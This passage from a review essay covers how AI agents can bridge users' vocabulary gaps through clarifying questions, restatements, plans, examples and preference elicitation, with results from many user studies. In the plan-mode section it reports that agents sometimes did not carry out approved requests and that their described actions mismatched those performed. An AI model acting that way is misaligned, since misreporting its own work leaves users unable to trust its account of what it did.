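Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations after questions matched people's stated preferences, while the system chose those details at random for the other group. Zheng and colleagues therefore can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable answer. However, the planted faults were equally wrong in both groups, and people who had answered questions felt better understood.

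An agent that asks about the wrong thing could therefore leave a user worse off. If it asks the shop owner which row contains his headings, he will say "the first one". He may then assume that the agent knows what he means by "lock" and check the result less carefully.

### Do simulated users make questions look better than they are?

Many results on clarifying questions come from simulated users, which usually have the full task description. In the image generation research that M R and colleagues review, for instance, simulated users can look at the intended picture while they answer. The café owner had no such description, and would not have known which parts of one to mention.

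*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike and were more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, objected less often when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. Of these differences, the less frequent objections matter most when a user lacks the right words, because an objection is often the first sign that the agent has misunderstood.

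*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer service tasks. The simulated users overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so they may be a particularly poor test of how an agent handles people whose wording differs from its own.

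A simulated user can also be worse than a person at answering questions. The one in *Clarify-Then-Search* had to say "unknown" to questions that most people could have answered. A real user can look at the screen, try something or remember what the task is for.

Experiments with simulated users, though, almost certainly overstate how well questions work when they contain terms a real user wouldn't know. A model can be told to play the shop owner who wants his headings to stay in view, but its training data also includes the spreadsheet term for this, "freezing panes." It would choose correctly whether the agent asked about frozen panes or about keeping the row on the screen, so both questions would get the same score.

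## Does it help if the agent restates the request in its own terms?

When the shop owner asks for the top row to be locked, the agent can guess silently or ask him what he means. It can also restate the request by telling him what it is about to do, such as "I'll protect the top row, so that nobody can type in it", and let him accept or correct it. He then doesn't have to describe what he wants from scratch, and if he replies "No, I just want to see it while I scroll", the agent can freeze the row instead.

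A restatement helps only if it describes the result in words users can compare with what they want. If a user asks the agent to lock the top row, "I'll lock the top row" repeats his own word, so he will agree to it whatever the agent plans to do. "I'll apply sheet protection to row 1" doesn't help either, because it uses a term he doesn't know. Describing the result can also show users a distinction they were missing. If the agent tells the café owner that the logo will look sharp on a screen but blur on a large sign, the owner learns that there was a choice. As with a question, though, the agent first has to realise that the detail matters.

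Wen and colleagues found that answers were often worse when they came with stated assumptions, but no user in their experiment could correct an assumption. A restatement lets the user make corrections, unlike a hidden rewriting, in which a system rewords the request before passing it to a model and shows the user only the model's output.

### How two people settle on a word

A restatement might also teach the user the missing word, as people do for one another in conversation. In *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (1996), the psychologist Susan Brennan describes five experiments on how this happens. People in different conversations chose the same term for a common object only about 10 percent of the time, much as Furnas and colleagues would have predicted. But within a conversation, the two speakers soon settled on a term and tended to keep it.

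Three of the experiments, which she ran with Herbert Clark, used pairs of people who could not see each other and had to arrange identical picture cards in the same order. At first the set contained only one fish, so "fish" was enough. The researchers then added other fish, and people needed a longer term, such as "the rainbow fish". After the researchers removed the extra cards, "fish" would have been enough again, but people still used exactly the same terms as before 46 to 52 percent of the time. They were more likely to do so after four rounds with the extra cards than after one, and less likely with a new partner. Brennan concludes that each pair had formed a "conceptual pact", a temporary agreement to think of the object in a particular way.

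In the other two experiments, students asked questions of what they believed was a computer, typing in one and speaking in the other. If a student asked what college Aida attended, the system might use "college" in its answer, use "school" without commenting on the change, or first ask whether by "college" the student meant "school". The table shows how often students used the system's word the next time they referred to the same thing.

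| How the system introduced its word | Text (%) | Speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Used it without comment | 37 | 58 |
| Asked whether the user meant it | 94 | 88 |

Students also used the system's new word less often if they talked about other things before referring to the same thing again. With text, they used it 72 percent of the time when they referred to the thing again immediately and 59 percent of the time when they talked about other things first. With speech, the figures were 87 and 59 percent.

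An agent that wants to teach the shop owner the word "freeze" should therefore put it next to his own word by asking, "By 'lock', do you mean freeze, so that the row stays in view?" He is less likely to pick it up from a report that the top row is frozen. But the students already knew both "college" and "school", and switching between familiar words is easier than learning a new one. They may also have switched to avoid another error message. Brennan mentions a proposal that people adopt a computer's terms because they expect it to be inflexible. Current models accept almost any wording, so that pressure has largely gone, and users may adopt fewer of an agent's words.

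A longer study found that people do learn a system's language without being corrected, but only part of it. In *Learning to Speak to a Spoken Language System*, Levow followed 14 new users of a telephone service for email, calendars and weather over several months. After their first hundred utterances, they made significantly fewer requests in words or phrasings that the system didn't recognise. They did this partly by narrowing their vocabulary, from an average of 54 different words per hundred spoken to 35, while the system's developers used 50. Any two users had only about half their words in common. People seem to find a few phrases that work and keep using them, so a user who has learned one useful term from an agent won't necessarily learn another.

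### Turning code back into words

In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) built restatement into a spreadsheet. The user typed a request, and Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, turned it into a short program. The system ran the program and showed the result but not the code. A separate translator then turned the code into numbered steps in plain language, which the user could edit and submit as a new request.

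One task was to find how many times New Orleans had won the Super Bowl. The table had separate columns for the winner and the host city, and Codex sometimes counted the games played in New Orleans instead. The result was a number, which gave little sign of the mistake. But the first step read "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans", and one participant said they immediately saw the error and redirected the system to the winners.

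The translator produced the steps from the code by fixed rules rather than relying on a language model's account of what the program did. The steps also had to work as instructions, and when the researchers fed them back in, the new program gave the same output about 85 percent of the time. Explaining the program to users and instructing the model sometimes called for different words. "String" works very well in instructions to the model about a column that contains text, but it means nothing to most spreadsheet users, so the researchers used "text" after checking that it still worked with the model.

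They tested the system on 24 people. Half used it, and half used a version that gave general advice, such as describing the task in steps and saying what type of result to expect. Everyone solved all three tasks. The group with restatements took about 33 minutes, compared with 28 for the other group, and averaged 4.5 requests on the last task, compared with 2.4. Neither difference was statistically significant, and there was no measurable difference in effort or ease of use.

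Liu and colleagues' evidence of benefits comes from watching and interviewing the participants. People with restatements were better at recognising that an answer was partly right and building on it. Seven of the 12 picked up words and phrasing from the steps, and one said they could see "what words and language and vocabulary it's working with". Only three of the 24 participants had little or no programming experience, so the study is weak evidence about complete beginners.

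In 2023, users needed agents to restate their requests partly because Codex responded well to some wordings and badly to others. Models now handle far more wordings, so a restatement is more useful for checking that the agent understood the request than for teaching users how to phrase it. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor have a plan mode for this purpose, as Felder, Cena and Chen describe in *Waypoint* (2026). The agent studies the project, writes out what it intends to change, and waits for approval.

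A plan comes before the work, so the user can stop a mistake before it happens. But the spreadsheet steps recorded what the program had done, while a plan only describes what the agent is supposed to do, so even a user who has corrected a plan still needs to check the result. Felder and colleagues followed 51 requests that developers had added while reviewing plans and that the agent had included in the final version. The agent failed to fully carry out nine of them. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that the most common agent error in its preliminary study was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it performed.

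### Rewriting that the user never sees

Image generators, by contrast, often reword requests without telling the user. People tend to write short requests, but the generators respond better to detailed ones, so a language model fills in the detail. For example, DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image generator, passed each request through GPT-4 first by default.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how automatic prompt rewriting affected people who knew exactly what they wanted. They showed each of 1,893 participants a picture and asked them to reproduce it in ten or more attempts. One group used the older DALL-E 2. A second used DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 instructed not to change their prompts, an instruction it mostly followed. A third used DALL-E 3 with the usual rewriting. None of the participants knew that a model might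 be changing their words.

Without rewriting, DALL-E 3 produced pictures closer to the originals than DALL-E 2 did, by 0.0164 on a computed similarity scale. When GPT-4 rewrote the requests, that gain fell 58 percent, to 0.0069. The researchers read the rewritten requests and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

The participants' own rewording helped much more. When the researchers ran requests written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, they got only about half of the full gain. The other half came from people adjusting to the newer model, for example by writing requests that were 24 percent longer on average. They adjusted by trial and error, and Jahani and colleagues suggest that hidden rewriting can interfere with that process. If a picture of a lighthouse includes a storm, the user can't tell whether the storm came from their own wording or GPT-4's.

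The task put rewriting at a disadvantage, because any invented detail took the picture further from the original. Someone who just wants a nice picture of a lighthouse may be glad of an added storm. The models tested are also old, and newer rewriters learn from the images their prompts produce. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) trains a rewriter using a model that scores the images. *PEvolve* (2026) draws general rules from earlier results, and its rewriter did better with these rules than with its initial ones on all three kinds of task tested. The paper also warns that rules based on a few results may fail in other cases. Image scores can help when the generator handles a clear request badly, but they can't reflect a wish that the user left out.

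The simplest remedy is to show the user the rewritten request, which makes it a restatement. The user may still not understand it, like the puzzled participant in the *PromptCharm* study.

### Do people check what they approve?

The main objection to restatement is that a user who lacks the right term may approve a description they don't understand. High approval rates don't rule this out. Felder and colleagues cite a system whose users approved 82 percent of its coding plans, but point out that this doesn't show how carefully anyone had read them. Five of the ten software practitioners they interviewed had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change or inspect the code later. One said that constant requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

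People do no better with everyday tasks. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people to judge an agent's plans for six tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws, but most participants trusted whichever plan they saw. Between 75 and 97 percent judged correctly whether to trust the sound plans, depending on the task and on how much they could intervene, compared with 3 to 27 percent for the flawed plans.

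Half of the participants could edit the plans, and on average their edits worsened all three plans that were already sound. The edits improved one flawed plan, for exchanging currency, which put two transactions into a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left out one of the transactions unless the user split the step in two. The plan looked complete because it mentioned both transactions, and only users who remembered the one-action rule from the tutorial could see the problem. Even with editing, only 10 to 13 percent of attempts succeeded. The agent ran on GPT-3.5. A current model would write better plans, but users would then have even less reason to read them closely.

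Felder and colleagues built a system that lists each of the agent's assumptions with the evidence for it, hides technical detail until the user asks for it, and lets the user comment on any part. Sixteen developers used it for one task and an ordinary plan mode for another. With the new system they corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7 in plan mode, and were more willing to let the agent go ahead. They also spent longer reviewing and revising the plan, 18.0 minutes compared with 8.2. Their scores on a three-question quiz about the project and the plan did not differ significantly. So short a quiz with only 16 people could have missed a modest improvement, but there is no sign that the developers were more willing to proceed because they understood more.

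The system treats every assumption as accepted unless the user rejects it, which avoids a long series of confirmations. This is sensible for developers, who can skim the list and stop at anything odd. But when users don't reject an assumption because they don't know what it means, the system still treats it as accepted.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when people checked an agent's finished work on the web. A new display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the paper's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable.

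A designer can also force people to think before they approve. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to work out what a step in the plan assumed, some had to say what would happen if an important step changed or failed, and the rest did both exercises or neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who imagined changes, but not significantly fewer than people who did neither exercise. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions gave less accurate feedback than people who did neither. Because these results conflict, the study only weakly supports asking people to look for assumptions,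 although Ghosh and colleagues recommend it.

None of these studies compared a plan in technical terms with the same plan in plain words. The developers knew most of the terms in their plans and still approved some plans they didn't understand. The shop owner knows far fewer terms, and if his agent proposes to "enable sheet protection with row 1 locked", he will recognise the word "locked" and probably say yes.

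## What do examples convey that words do not?

If an agent proposes to "enable sheet protection", the shop owner has to work out what that would do to his file. If it instead shows him the sheet scrolled down to row 300, with the headings still at the top, he can see what he would get. Similarly, the student who doesn't know the term "hanging indent" can photograph a page of references in a book and ask for that layout.

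To name something, people have to recall the word for it, which they can't do if they never learned it. They can still recognise it by comparing what they see with what they want. Interface designers call this principle "recognition over recall", and menus apply it by listing commands that people would otherwise have to remember. Ram and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". The student's photograph also shows the depth of the indent, the line spacing and the order of author and title, which would take a paragraph to describe.

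A user can supply an example (as the student does), label one as right or wrong, correct one the agent produced, or choose between two.

### Which rules fit the example?

In programming by example, the user gives an input and the output they want, and the system looks for a program that turns one into the other. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) described a method that does this for text in a fraction of a second, and Excel's Flash Fill feature grew out of it. The basic idea is to keep only the rules that fit every example so far.

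Suppose the shop owner has a column of customer names and types "J. Smith" next to "John Smith". At least three rules fit:

| Rule | John Smith | Mary Jones | Ann Marie Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial plus last word | J. Smith | M. Jones | A. Lee |
| Initial plus second word | J. Smith | M. Jones | A. Marie |
| Initial plus everything after the first space | J. Smith | M. Jones | A. Marie Lee |

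A second example with a two-word name, such as Mary Jones, gives the system no new information, because all three rules produce the same output. For Ann Marie Lee, each rule produces a different output. If the rules are equally likely, learning the correct output provides log₂(3), or 1.58 bits of information. If the system gives the last-word rule a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, it still provides 0.92 bits on average. The shop owner has no reason to think of this name, since he doesn't know which rules the system is considering. The system should therefore choose the example and ask him what the output should be.

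Finding the best example is easy with three rules and one column of names, but *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) shows that it is hard in general. The paper proposes a greedy method that picks the most informative example at each step.

The system could instead fill in the whole column and wait for corrections. Suppose it writes "A. Marie" for Ann Marie Lee. Two rules remain if the shop owner only marks this as wrong, but only one remains if he changes it to "A. Lee", so a correction can give the system more information than a label. However, he has to notice the mistake first, and it may be in row 640 of 900.

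In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues identify users' lack of confidence in the resulting program as a main obstacle to programming-by-example systems. Mayer reports in a doctoral thesis that people made fewer errors and felt more confident when a system pointed out ambiguities or asked about them.

Eliminating rules works only if the right one is on the list. If the shop owner wants both "A. Lee" and "V. van Gogh" for Vincent van Gogh, none of the three rules fits. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) addresses this by allowing an infinite set of programs and using a language model to help assign each a probability in advance.

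A system can also learn from which example the user picked. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2024) builds on work that treats giving examples as a cooperative game, in which the system assumes the user is trying to be helpful. If the shop owner starts with Ann Marie Lee in a column of mostly two-word names, he probably chose her name because middle names matter to him.

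### Tests as examples of what a program should do

TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft, applies the same idea to programs written by a language model. Its examples are tests, each consisting of an input and the output that the program should give. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly, so that either answer will remove about half of them.
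4. The user says whether the output is right, and TiCoder drops the candidates that disagree. It can then show another test.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "the shared elements from two lists". TiCoder has the user say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder keeps the programs that list each shared element once. A programmer would call the two possible results a multiset and a set, but the user can answer without knowing either term.

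The first paper on the system, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), found that TiCoder needed an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions to find a test that matched the user's intent. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, then tried the method with 15 programmers. In each of three tasks, the programmers had to pick the one correct program from five candidates. The table shows how they did with different kinds of help.

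| What the participant did first | Correct (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and saw all five programs | 40 | 328 |
| Judged two tests as right or wrong | 84 | 284 |
| Supplied the correct output for two tests | 64 | 254 |

Only the improvement from 40 to 84 percent is statistically significant. The differences in time are not, but participants reported less mental effort with either kind of test.

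One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw this answer approved it, but half of the people who had to supply it wrote 3. This may be because recognising an answer is easier than producing one, but Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had shown it to them. A wrong answer eliminates the correct program, so they recommend letting users skip a test they are unsure about.

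The study had only 15 participants, all of whom could program. Lahiri, one of its authors, later described them as professional developers, but the study lists nine of them as academics.

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on two sets of short programming problems, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one set, a version of GPT-4 solved 67 percent of the problems without help, 82 percent after the user judged one test and 84 percent after five. The paper reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points when the user also supplies correct outputs, but the results in its table average about 34. Current models solve most such problems on the first attempt, so they have less to gain.

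More recent work shows that models can ignore the examples they are given. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, gave five models vague descriptions such as "Remove duplicates from a list", together with three tests. Two versions of the tests had the same inputs, but the outputs kept the numbers in their original order in one version and were sorted in the other. A model succeeded if it wrote a correct program for both versions. Across 120 such pairs, the best model succeeded 66 percent of the time and the worst two 11 percent. They often followed the rule they would have used anyway and ignored the tests. When the researchers stated the rules in words, the two best models followed them every time.

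These were small open models with their reasoning switched off, and a leading model would probably do better. Still, a user who can state a rule should give both the rule and examples. An agent should also check its work against the examples, as TiCoder does by running the tests and discarding programs that fail. In Fakhoury and colleagues' experiment, putting one test in GPT-4's instructions raised its success rate from 67 to 78 percent, while having TiCoder use one answer to filter GPT-4's programs raised it to 82 percent.

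### Learning from marks and choices

A search system can't eliminate rules in this way, because relevance is a matter of degree. Under relevance feedback, the user marks some results as relevant and others as irrelevant, and the system adjusts the query. The classic method is a formula that Joseph Rocchio published in 1971. It represents the query and each document as a list of word weights:

new query = *a* × old query + *b* × average of relevant documents − *c* × average of irrelevant documents

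Common values for *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 0.75 and 0.15. Suppose the shop owner searches for "lock", marks a page about freezing panes as relevant and marks a page about protecting cells as irrelevant:

| Word | Old query | Relevant page | Irrelevant page | New query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lock | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 + 0.75 − 0.45 = 1.30 |
| freeze | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 + 3.00 − 0 = 3.00 |
| password | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 0 − 0.30 = −0.30 |

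Systems usually raise negative weights to zero. "Freeze" now counts more than twice as much as "lock", although the shop owner has never typed it and may not have noticed it on the page. The method depends on the search returning at least one good page, and the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study couldn't have marked the documents they never saw.

With matters of taste, people may find it hard to say whether a single design is good, but easy to say which of two they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It gives each option a strength and assumes that:

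probability of choosing A over B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose a client looking for a "trustworthy" checkout page prefers design A to B three times out of four, and B to C two times out of three. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these choices exactly. They also predict that the client would choose A over C with probability 6/7, or about 86 percent, even though the client never compared those two designs.

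To predict choices between new designs, a system has to base the strengths on features that designs share, such as colour or spacing. The model also places all options on a single scale, so it can't represent a client who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### One person's taste in interfaces

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) studied how many choices it takes to learn what someone likes, using phone screens designed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty people each judged the same 600 pairs of screens. Two people picked the same screen only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. They agreed most on forms (72 percent) and least on screens such as media players and camera apps (54 to 57 percent).

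Thirteen of the participants explained their choices for the 106 pairs that had divided participants most evenly. Many mentioned the same features, such as pictures, readability and whether the background was light or dark, but they wanted different things from those features or ranked them differently.

Peng and colleagues therefore describe a new user as a mixture of earlier users, instead of fitting a Bradley–Terry score for each design. The earlier users start with equal weight, and each choice the new user makes between two designs shifts weight towards those who would probably have chosen the same way. For example, if one earlier user would have made the first choice with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.4, the first user now counts twice as much. The system picks each pair to reveal as much as possible about which earlier users the new user resembles. To predict a preference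 between two new screens, it finds similar pairs that the earlier users judged and takes a weighted vote.

The choices themselves added little. Before a new user had made any, the system predicted their preferences correctly 61.1 percent of the time by giving all earlier users an equal vote. After eight choices, which take two to three minutes, it was right 62.1 percent of the time.

The researchers then tested the system on 12 new people, who each wrote a description of their taste and made eight choices. The participants compared designs from four methods for each of 20 requests, such as a request for a particular kind of app screen.

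| How the system produced the design | Comparisons won (%) |
|---|---|
| Without information about the user | 41 |
| From the user's written description | 48 |
| Best of 16 designs based on the description, picked by a language model that also read it | 51 |
| Best of the same 16 designs, picked by the preference system | 60 |

The preference system and the language model picked the same design in only 23 of 240 cases. People's descriptions also left out some of what they wanted. For example, people who said they liked minimal screens sometimes chose a fuller one because the extra information made browsing easier.

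The 60 percent result doesn't show that eight choices reveal more than a written description does. The preference system also used 20 other people's judgements, which the language model did not have. The choices added little in the earlier test, so much of the advantage may have come from those judgements. A fairer comparison would include the preference system's results before the user has made any choices.

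### Showing writers what they could change

In all these methods, someone has to choose which examples to show. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) uses the model's own variation to choose them. It is designed for writers who feel that something is wrong with a draft but can't say what.

DimSteer has a model write 30 responses to the same request and records its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. DimSteer then finds up to three directions along which these numbers vary most. A second model compares responses from the two ends of each direction and gives the difference a name, such as "formality". The writer sees a slider for each direction, with a sample of text from each end. Moving a slider shifts the activations along that direction while the model rewrites the draft, and the writer can highlight what changed. Writers can also name a quality themselves and get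 a slider for it.

Sixteen people who regularly used AI for writing revised five short texts with DimSteer and five by typing instructions to the same model. Before seeing DimSteer's sliders, they wrote down what they wanted to change.

| | Typed instructions | DimSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
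| Success in their own view (median, out of 7) | 6 | 6 |

All 16 participants said that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in writing. For some, a slider supplied a missing word. One participant had wanted a work message to have "more seriousness" and recognised "formality" as what they meant. Another wanted a storm description to feel more uncomfortable and liked a slider called "dissonance", saying "I couldn't think of how to describe it". For others, the sliders showed distinctions they hadn't considered, which is harder to do with a question.

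Although DimSteer took less effort, only eight of the 16 participants said they would choose it over the other system for their own writing. Several wanted to combine sliders with typed instructions, which DimSteer allows, but the researchers had told them to rely on the sliders. The participants were also unsure whether each slider changed only the quality on its label.

Because the comparison was with typed instructions alone, the benefit could come from having sliders at all, whatever their source. In a follow-up, eight other people compared DimSteer's labels with ones that GPT-5.6 Luna simply suggested. They preferred DimSteer's sets in 21 of 32 comparisons, but judged the individual labels about equally useful (81 and 84 percent). No independent raters assessed the finished texts.

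The method can't reveal a choice that the model always makes the same way. If all 30 drafts of a speech run to ten minutes, the speaker won't learn from any slider that five minutes was an option. In an earlier test, DimSteer's top two directions covered only about 44 percent of the changes people asked for.

### Where examples mislead

An example fits many rules, some of which depend on accidental features. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary user, Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo as an example, but she happens to be the only person in it who is smiling and the only one with blonde hair. The system could equally conclude that it should blur everyone who isn't smiling, or everyone who isn't blonde. An agent given the student's photograph might likewise copy the book's typeface along with its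 indents.

More examples help only if they differ in the right ways. Barnaby and colleagues tested an earlier system that chooses which examples to ask about, and they answered all its questions correctly. It found the right program for only 77.5 percent of tasks that involved reorganising tables and other structured data, mainly because several programs gave the same results on every available input and the system had to pick one at random. If the shop owner's list contains only two-word names, any of the three rules will fill it in correctly, and he won't discover which one he has until someone with a three-word name, such as Ann Marie Lee, places an order.

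Labelling can be difficult too. In the same paper, 18 computing students labelled examples correctly only 64 percent of the time and did better on multiple-choice questions in words. They often overlooked or misidentified things in photographs.

Examples also help only if people look at them. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), 11 participants said they did not always engage with the tests a coding assistant had written. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) suggests comparing asking people to approve every test with asking them only a few targeted questions, which would interrupt them less.

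The user may have no example to give. Ram and colleagues point out that a system that accepts examples instead of descriptions assumes the user can find one. The student had a book, but the café owner had no sharp two-metre sign to photograph. Offering a set of options avoids this problem if the set contains what the user wants.

Finally, a picture shows only visible differences. A screenshot taken at row 300 shows whether the headings stay in view, but no screenshot shows whether a row can be edited. The agent would have to show the shop owner what happens when somebody types in a heading. The café owner's two kinds of logo file look identical on a screen. The agent could show both enlarged to two metres, but only if it knew there was going to be a sign.

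## Do questions or examples work better when the two are compared?

An agent has to know there will be a two-metre sign before it can show the café owner how each logo file would look on it, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. The student who photographed a page of references used one example to convey what might have taken several questions. Each method seems to suit a different kind of user, and a few studies have tried both on the same task.

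### GPT-4 as an interviewer

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, gave 388 people five minutes each to convey a preference to GPT-4. The study covered three subjects on which people differ:

- *Articles*: which ones the person would like to read online.
- *Morals*: when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.
- *Email addresses*: which strings of text a program should accept as an address.

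Each participant used one method. Some wrote a paragraph about their preference. GPT-4 gave others made-up examples to judge, such as "user_name-123@example.org", or asked them yes-or-no questions or open questions. When the preference was about articles, two more groups judged real articles from a large collection.

Participants then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers tracked how this score improved minute by minute, so a method did well if it gathered useful information early.

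For articles and morals, all three of GPT-4's methods reliably improved its predictions over those it made knowing nothing about the person. For email addresses, only the made-up examples did. Yes-or-no questions beat the participants' own paragraphs on all three subjects, though the advantage wasn't reliable for morals. For articles, GPT-4's methods, especially the open questions, reliably beat having people judge real articles.

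Made-up examples therefore did better for email addresses, and open questions did better for articles. This evidence is only suggestive, because the reported tests compare each method with a baseline, not with each other, and only about 20 people used each method for email addresses. But the pattern makes sense. Someone who mentions an interest in gardening has told the system that they may like hundreds of articles, while their opinion of one article reveals little about the next. Rules for email addresses depend on odd cases that people don't think of until they see one. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

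Participants generally found responding to GPT-4 less demanding than writing a paragraph, particularly when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. They also overrated their paragraphs. People who described the articles they liked rated their paragraphs' coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles.

The examples also drew out explanations in words, because participants could add to their answers. GPT-4 asked one person about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family. The person replied that they probably wouldn't have a problem with that, but would object to stealing it to get back at the corporation. They judged the example and also gave a reason that applies to other cases.

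Li and colleagues tried to prevent vocabulary gaps by telling GPT-4 to explain any jargon it used and by explaining terms such as "subdomain" in their instructions for the email task. An agent that asked questions without explaining its terms would probably do worse than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 is also long out of date. A current model would presumably ask better questions and make up better examples, but the comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use other tasks, so they don't show whether questions or examples have improved more.

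### Showing and telling

Much like a teacher, a person instructing an agent knows something and has to get it across. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) had people teach one another in a simple computer game. The learner steered a figure around a map to collect coloured shapes. Some shapes added a point and others subtracted one, but only the teacher could see which. Between rounds, the teacher either sent the learner a message or replayed the map while the learner watched.

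Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds. In the simplest version, a single feature decided an object's value, so all blue objects might be good. In harder versions, the value depended on a combination of features, and a teacher might have to write "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

After ten rounds, the researchers asked the learners for the value of each kind. Across 208 pairs, learners who had read messages knew more than learners who had watched demonstrations, and their lead grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who had watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, although this effect was weak. For example, someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good.

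A complex rule is hard to demonstrate because the learner may need many examples. If eight kinds of object can each be good or bad, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If all the rules are equally likely, learning the value of one kind eliminates half of them, which is 1 bit of information, so the learner needs eight examples. The message about pink and blue shapes supplies all 8 bits at once. Real learners expect a simple rule, so demonstrations work well for simple rules but can mislead learners about complex ones.

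In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers could see where the objects were and which ones were good, but not their shapes, colours or fills. They wrote messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which is no use on the next map. Their learners did much worse on the harder of two rules than learners whose teachers could see the features. They eventually learned the simpler rule, but scored fewer points along the way than learners who had watched demonstrations.

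Demonstrations worked almost as well without the missing features. In three quarters of them, the teacher simply collected as many points as possible, which doesn't require knowing what the good objects have in common.

Language did better only when teacher and learner could both refer to the features that mattered. A user with a vocabulary gap often can't, which is an argument for examples. The parallel is imperfect, because these teachers knew the word "triangle" but couldn't see the triangles. The student can see the indent and lacks only the word, so they can still write that the first line sticks out. All the teachers could see which objects were good, but both kinds of logo file looked equally good on the café owner's screen, so picking one as an example would have taught the agent nothing.

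Participants also rated how hard the game was. With the harder rule, teachers found demonstrating easy, but learners found it difficult to work out what the demonstrations meant. With an agent as the learner, the user has the easier task, which works well if the agent is good at finding the rule.

An earlier paper, also called *Show or Tell?* (2020), similarly describes demonstration as robust but unspecific, and language as more precise when it succeeds. Many teachers in that study who used chat named the most valuable objects immediately and mentioned only later, if at all, that others were worthless. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar division when computer programs taught one another, with demonstration working better on easy tasks and language on hard ones.

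Sumers and colleagues tested the two methods separately and did not let learners reply. Outside the laboratory, teachers usually talk while they demonstrate, and learners ask questions.

### Questions after a demonstration

Sarch, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Task Assistance with Multimodal Cues from a Single Demonstration*, tested a combination of this kind at Microsoft Research. Ten people gave 32 demonstrations of organising a room, shopping or going through a morning routine, while wearing a headset that recorded what was in front of them, where they looked and what they said. A different participant then tried to reproduce each result by asking an assistant questions, such as how many scoops of protein powder to use.

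This produced 415 questions, which the researchers used to test GPT-4o with different parts of the recording. A language model compared GPT-4o's answers with the correct ones and gave full, half or no marks.

| What GPT-4o had from the demonstration | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.9 |
| Video frames only | 48.4 |
| Video and gaze | 55.4 |
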